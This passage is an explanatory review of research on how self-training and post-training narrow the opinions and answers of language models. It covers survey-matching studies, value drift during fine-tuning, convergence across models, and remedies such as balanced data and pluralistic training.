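The sampling settings may be part of the reason. Wu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.75, which favors likely words by raising each next-word probability to the power of 4/3 and rescaling. If the same happened to the choice between two correct methods, a method with a 20% share would fall to about 14%, 8% and 4% over three rounds, even though the correctness check never rejected it.

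Wu and colleagues also gave the initial model up to 64 attempts at problems that only the later models had solved on the first try. It solved nearly all of them, so training had mostly made the model better at choosing among solutions it could already produce. When they trained on GSM8K and tested on algebra problems, the relative gap in accuracy between the easiest and hardest problems widened.

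### From unfiltered output to coherent output

Findings about training on unfiltered output apply only partly to coherence-based methods. Unfiltered training loses rare views through sampling luck, sampling settings, and errors in what each model learns. ICM assigns each question a single label, so the alternative label disappears from that question's training data in the first round, however common it was. Sampling luck therefore matters less than which answers ICM selects.

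The spread of the emotional style also shows that model collapse doesn't imply the minority always loses under coherence optimization. Still, selection can remove more rare material than unfiltered training does. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier work in which filtering removed rare kinds of output more than common ones, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that biases from selection and sampling tend to grow over repeated rounds.

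Qiu and colleagues' algorithm starts every round from the original model and carries over only the selected answers. They say that continuing to train the previous round's model instead usually leads to collapse. The biography experiment supports restarting as a way to preserve general knowledge, since the restarted models scored 7 to 13 points higher on MMLU after five rounds. But their gap scores still rose by about five points, so restarting did not protect the people who were unusual for their profession.

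Fresh human data are a more reliable safeguard, and they don't need labels. Ordinary text by people who hold a minority view would keep that view in the training data. Anchoring to the original model is cheaper than collecting new text, but it can preserve a view only at its level in that model, which may already have been too low.

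## Opinions and answers of released models: is the majority gaining ground?

To tell whether a model gives a minority view too little room, researchers need to know how many people hold it, which they usually learn from opinion surveys. In 2023 Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and the answers of 60 demographic groups. According to Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) in *Emulate or Estimate?*, Santurkar's team observed that models with only pretraining came closer to the survey answers than models with further training.

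Durmus and colleagues, also in 2023, compared models' opinions with those of different national populations. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, list this work among several studies in which models leaned towards the cultural assumptions of rich Western countries. Models told to answer as a member of some group often failed to reproduce that group's real spread of opinion. The models in these early studies are long out of date, but newer studies still use the same basic comparison.

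### One question on which people split 60/40

Suppose 60% of people answer A to a question and 40% answer B. Researchers can estimate a model's shares by reading the probabilities it gives to the answer letters, though these depend partly on the order of the options. They can also collect many free-form replies and sort them. Say the model turns out to answer A 99% of the time. The total variation distance, a standard measure, adds up the differences between the two sets of shares and halves the result:

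$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(|0.99 - 0.60| + |0.01 - 0.40|\right) = 0.39$$

If 1,000 people ask the question, about ten get B, compared with 400 if the model matched the survey. Turning 60/40 into 99/1 by sharpening would require raising both probabilities to a power of about 11 and renormalizing.

A model that answers A only 21% of the time is also 0.39 away from the survey, but it gives the minority's answer more often. The distance therefore doesn't show which side has gained. A test that records only the most likely answer misses the size of the difference, so it would score the 99/1 model as a perfect match.

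Whether 99/1 is a fault depends on what the model is supposed to do.

| Aim | What 1,000 users get | Distance from the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Match the population | 600 get A and 400 get B | 0 |
| Give the most common answer | All get A | 0.40 |
| Match the average person | All get a position between A and B | 1.00, if nobody surveyed holds it |
| Present several reasonable views | All get the case for A and the case for B | Undefined, because the reply picks neither |

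Matching the population's mix of views makes sense for simulating a survey, but it is an odd way to advise someone, because a user who happens to get one view learns nothing about the others. Overton pluralism means presenting the range of views that a public treats as acceptable, known as the Overton window. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) distinguishes it from distributional pluralism (matching the population's shares) and steerable pluralism (arguing for whichever view the user requests).

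### The same survey before and after post-training

Post-training is everything a developer does to a model after pretraining. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Developers often follow this with reinforcement learning and preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers.

Grief-Albert and colleagues compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 economic questions that Pew asked in 2019. In one test, the model repeatedly answered in its own words as an individual respondent, and another model sorted the replies into the survey's four options. In the other, the model stated what share of people would choose each option. The researchers ran both tests for the general public and for six groups, such as Republicans and Protestants. The table gives the average total variation distance from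 the real shares, so a lower number means a closer match.

| Model | Answering as individuals: base | Answering as individuals: post-trained | Stating the shares: base | Stating the shares: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The post-trained models were much worse than the base models at producing a realistic range of answers, but mostly better at describing one, so post-training had evidently not erased their information about minority opinion. Their replies also repeated each other's phrasing 8 to 14 times as much as the base models' replies did, even though the researchers sampled them at a high temperature to encourage variety.

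The base models' advantage is less impressive than it looks, because giving each of the four options 25% would score 0.271, about the same as the base models. But on a second measure, which counts choosing a neighbouring option as a smaller error than choosing a distant one, the base models beat that even split in 20 of 21 comparisons.

The base models shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while the post-trained models roughly doubled them. A post-trained model playing a Republican seems to answer as a stereotypical Republican and rarely express the views of Republicans who disagree with their party.

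### The stance comes from the fine-tuning data

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four small Llama and Qwen models through post-training. At regular intervals they asked the models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, and GPT-4o classified each reply as supportive, neutral or opposed. Most of the change in stance happened during supervised fine-tuning, and its direction depended on the fine-tuning data.

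About 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, are neutral. Training one Llama model on WildChat raised its share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. In Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, 67% of the relevant examples are supportive. Training the same model on Alpaca raised its share of supportive answers by 15 points and left the share of neutral ones almost unchanged.

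Preference training on popular datasets then changed the stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the data, in which the better and worse answers in a pair usually take the same stance. But supportive answers on climate change still rose by 20 points under one method and 27 under another. When the researchers built pairs whose answers took opposing stances, direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, strongly amplified a stance the model already held but moved the model only partway towards the opposite stance.

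Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, directly controlled the mixture of opinions in the training data. They took OpinionQA questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, differed in their most common answer. They built 11 training sets in which the first group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100%. After training three base models on rephrased versions of half the questions, they measured how often each model's answers matched each group's.

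On the questions covered in training, the models exaggerated the mixture by 5.5 to 14.2 percentage points on average, depending on the model and the pair of groups. An exaggeration of 12 points would turn a 70/30 mixture into 82/18. A model that always took the more common side would have exaggerated the mixture by 25 points on average.

The scoring could produce some of this exaggeration, because it counts only the model's most likely answer. A model that had learned a 70/30 split perfectly would be scored as giving the 70% answer every time. But Liu and colleagues still found exaggeration when they used the full probabilities. On questions not covered in training, the models leaned in the same direction as the training data, but mostly by less. Letting the models reason before answering brought their answers close to the actual mixture.

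### Whose views lose share

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, models exaggerated whichever opinion was more common in their training data, regardless of how many people held it. In a comparison of evangelical Protestants with everyone else, models trained mostly on evangelicals' answers exaggerated those answers, even though evangelicals are a minority of Americans. Post-training can therefore move a model away from a population's majority as well as towards it.

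A shift towards neutral answers, like the one that WildChat produced, reduces both sides' share of answers. Giving more neutral answers also differs from covering both sides. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites a benchmark on which models that covered more viewpoints tended to be somewhat less politically neutral.

*POW* (2025) used writing tasks to test indirectly which political positions released models will express. The models leaned left and liberal, and most seemed unable or unwilling to argue for the authoritarian left or the liberal right. Some of these positions have few supporters, but a model that leans left also underrepresents right-wing views that many voters hold.

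A model's stance can also depend on its role. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, models gave balanced answers to contested questions but took sides when they acted as judges, for example by recommending vegetarianism on health and environmental grounds. In ICM, a model judges whether claims are true, so a chatbot's balanced replies may not reliably predict the labels it would produce.

### Do different models give the same answers?

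*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) argues that people who consult several assistants will often get the same opinion. The researchers had more than 70 models answer 100 open-ended requests from real users, 50 times each, and converted every response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Two responses with the same meaning have a similarity close to 1. For a single model, the average similarity between responses to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river.

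Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people rate each of 750 responses. Reward models' scores followed the average human rating less closely on the responses people disagreed about most. Training on such scores might favour one of several answers that people like about equally. This could partly explain the convergence, but Jiang and colleagues did not test it.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object mainly that Jiang and colleagues' study lacks a proper comparison. Responses to different requests have a similarity of about 0.11, which Jiang and colleagues themselves describe as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. Any two relevant responses to the same request will score far higher. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time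 as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of all pairs scored above 0.8 under one sampling method, so some convergence remains, but much less than the first comparison suggested.

They also counted ideas directly and found that 90% of the original responses they could obtain, and 80.5% of 750 new ones, described time as a river, so a single idea does dominate. Neither study has a human comparison, so we don't know whether people would be any more original, especially as the river is one of the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses online but dropped them because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

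*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) counts exact matches instead of measuring similarity. Parikh gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only," eight times each. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of responses. Oak accounted for 95% of the trees. When the prompt was just to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

For 20 of the categories, Parikh compared the models with US undergraduates who had listed examples about two decades earlier. The most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers on average, but only 36% of the students' first answers. The models rarely gave the students' second most common first answers. For example, 14% of the students named orange as their first fruit, but it accounted for only 3 of the models' 828 answers. The comparison is rough because the students were listing as many examples as they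 could. The gap remained when Parikh gave each model a single vote.

When models avoid the top answer, they also tend to choose the same alternative. Of the answers that named a condiment other than ketchup, 91% were mustard. Asking several models instead of one may therefore recover few of the rarer answers.

The models' top answer matched the human one in only five of the 14 categories with full human data. When asked for a country, two thirds of the students named the United States, while the models named it twice in 820 answers and mostly chose countries such as Japan, France and Canada. The models' top answer was also the category's most common word in general text in only 14 of the 96 categories, though this test is imperfect because how often a word appears differs from how often writers give it as an example. One answer can thus dominate across models without being the majority answer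 among people or the most frequent word in the corpus.

There is no clear sign that newer models in general are more alike. Successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models gave more conventional answers, but several of the latest Claude models gave less conventional answers than their predecessors. When Parikh compared only models in the same size tier, the overall trend was too weak to distinguish from chance.

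### How much was there before post-training

Olmo 3 is useful for finding where the narrowing begins because its developers released a copy of the model after each stage of post-training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 responses per prompt from 13 of these copies on 15 tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The "Think" version learned from the reasoning of two other models. The "Instruct" version started from Think's first stage and was then trained on a wider range of sources. A third group of models went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

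| Version | SFT | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | -62 | -4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | -38 | -23 | -5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | -7 | 93% |

On prompts about contested values, Think's responses lost 78% of their diversity, but that figure doesn't measure how many positions disappeared. A separate test for contradictions between responses still found many in Think's answers to these prompts and fewer in Instruct's, although it could not tell real differences of opinion from incoherence. Some of the lost diversity also came from wrong answers. When the researchers counted only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on one set of programming problems and 83% on a test of following instructions.

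Fortier, Chen and West argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) that the narrowing is already latent in the base model. They fine-tuned a Llama base model on about 1,000 examples, including 30 metaphors on unrelated topics to teach it the format. The model then clearly favoured certain metaphors on four of five test topics, such as the river for time, although none of these metaphors had appeared in the training data.

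Next they added one metaphor for each topic. If it used the model's favourite idea, that idea rose to between 48% and 92% of responses. If it used the sixth most common idea, that idea reached only 1% to 12%. The model did not pick up a deliberately odd comparison with food at all. The base model also showed strong favourites without any fine-tuning if its prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help." 87% of its metaphors for time were then rivers.

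Parikh's tests of Olmo and other open models mostly agree. Given a list of about six common answers, the base models already ranked the census's top answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. In the largest Olmo model, SFT did not raise this share, but it raised the average probability of the top answer from 44% to 58%, which looks like sharpening.

However, fine-tuning can also introduce an answer. The Olmo base model never produced "serendipity" in 199 attempts, but after SFT it did so 14% of the time. Fortier and colleagues also taught the model an odd metaphor for time by repeating it five to seven times in the training data. Their claim that fine-tuning cannot introduce a new answer therefore holds only for answers that are rare in the fine-tuning data, as minority views usually are. A single example may barely raise the probability of a view that is unlikely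 under the pretrained prior.

### Could coherence be the cause?

Developers train released models on a mix of human preferences, written principles, answers from other models and the model's own answers. Any of these could narrow a model's range of opinions. Even narrowing that looks like sharpening doesn't prove that a model had coherence-based training, because Olmo showed it after a first stage that trained it to imitate other models.

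Models can even pick up opinions from training data that contain none. Liu and colleagues trained Llama models to lean towards one group or the other, then had them answer 5,000 questions about maths, general knowledge or the meaning of sentences. Smaller models trained on these answers picked up some of their teacher's lean on average, whichever smaller model or set of questions the researchers used. Removing political questions from a self-training dataset would therefore not guarantee that a model's political opinions stay unchanged.

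None of these studies compares a model's survey answers before and after coherence-based training. Alizadeh and colleagues applied ICM to moral questions, but scored it against labels that annotators largely agreed on. Canavan and colleagues found that bootstrapping was overconfident about political claims, but they did not train a model on the results. A direct test would ask a base model the OpinionQA questions before and after training on ICM's labels, and compare its answers with those of a copy trained on human labels.

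Liu and colleagues' results give one reason for concern about ICM, because it ends with ordinary fine-tuning on the finished labels. If 70% of those labels on a contested topic took one side, the fine-tuning could increase that side's share further, on top of any effect of ICM's search. Reinforcement learning itself seems less concerning, since the Olmo models that skipped the earlier stages kept 93% of their diversity. But their rewards did not come from a majority vote of the model's own answers, so the result may not apply to methods like TTRL.

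### Ways to keep several views

The easiest remedy is a different prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings on 15 models, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. The most effective ones reduced the most common idea from 48% to about 34% of the responses that a labelling model could classify. But the share of responses it could not classify rose from 20% to around 40%, and the number of distinct ideas did not clearly increase. Parikh found a similar limit. When he asked 44 models for an *unusual* fruit, 44% of the answers were durian.

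Balancing the training data works better, at least for known disputes. Liu and colleagues started with 11 versions of a Llama model, whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0% to 99%. Another round of SFT on data with between 40% and 60% of the examples from each side could bring every version back to an even split. DPO needed a clear majority of examples from the opposing side to correct a strong lean, and some combinations with reinforcement learning never corrected it.

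However, SFT also exaggerates any imbalance left in the data. The developer must know in advance which questions are contested and what the sides are, and must also choose how to split the data between them. An even split would misrepresent a public that divides 60/40.

Skipping SFT preserves variety but loses much of the benefit of post-training. The Olmo models post-trained with only reinforcement learning kept nearly all of the base model's variety in creative writing, but a judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. The judge preferred the Think and Instruct versions' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

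A developer can train a model to reproduce a population's shares, as Xiao and colleagues did with their entropy bonus against preference collapse. A developer can also ask a post-trained model to state the shares, then report them or draw answers from them. In Grief-Albert and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.6 stated the shares most accurately, with an average distance of 0.142 from the true shares. On a two-option question, an error of that size would turn 60/40 into 74/26 or 46/54, and the second would get the majority wrong.

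The goal of Overton pluralism is to include every reasonable view in one response, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to pursue it. Measuring success requires a list of the views a good response should contain. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes two benchmarks that take such lists from people. OvertonBench uses people's judgments of whether a response represents their own view, while PluralEval extracts opinions from public discussions, groups similar ones, and checks which groups a response covers.

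*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the result depends on who proposed the views and who judged them reasonable. It also warns that an overall score can hide the fact that rare views were left out.

A stricter aim is to make the model as good as possible for the group it serves worst. Suppose one group wants answer A, the other wants B, and the model answers A with probability $q$. The first group gets what it wants with probability $q$, and the second with probability $1-q$. If the groups are 60% and 40% of the population, average satisfaction is

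$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

Average satisfaction is highest at $q = 1$, when the minority gets nothing. The satisfaction of the worse-off group is highest at $q = 0.5$, which lowers the average from 60% to 50%. This 50/50 split is still best for the worse-off group when the minority is only 1% of the population, but the average then falls from 99% to 50%. A response that presents both views could satisfy each group better than the 50/50 split does, but only if people accept seeing their view next to its rival. None of these experiments trained a model for its worst-served group, so it is unknown how much average satisfaction would fall in practice. Such training would also require deciding which groups to count.
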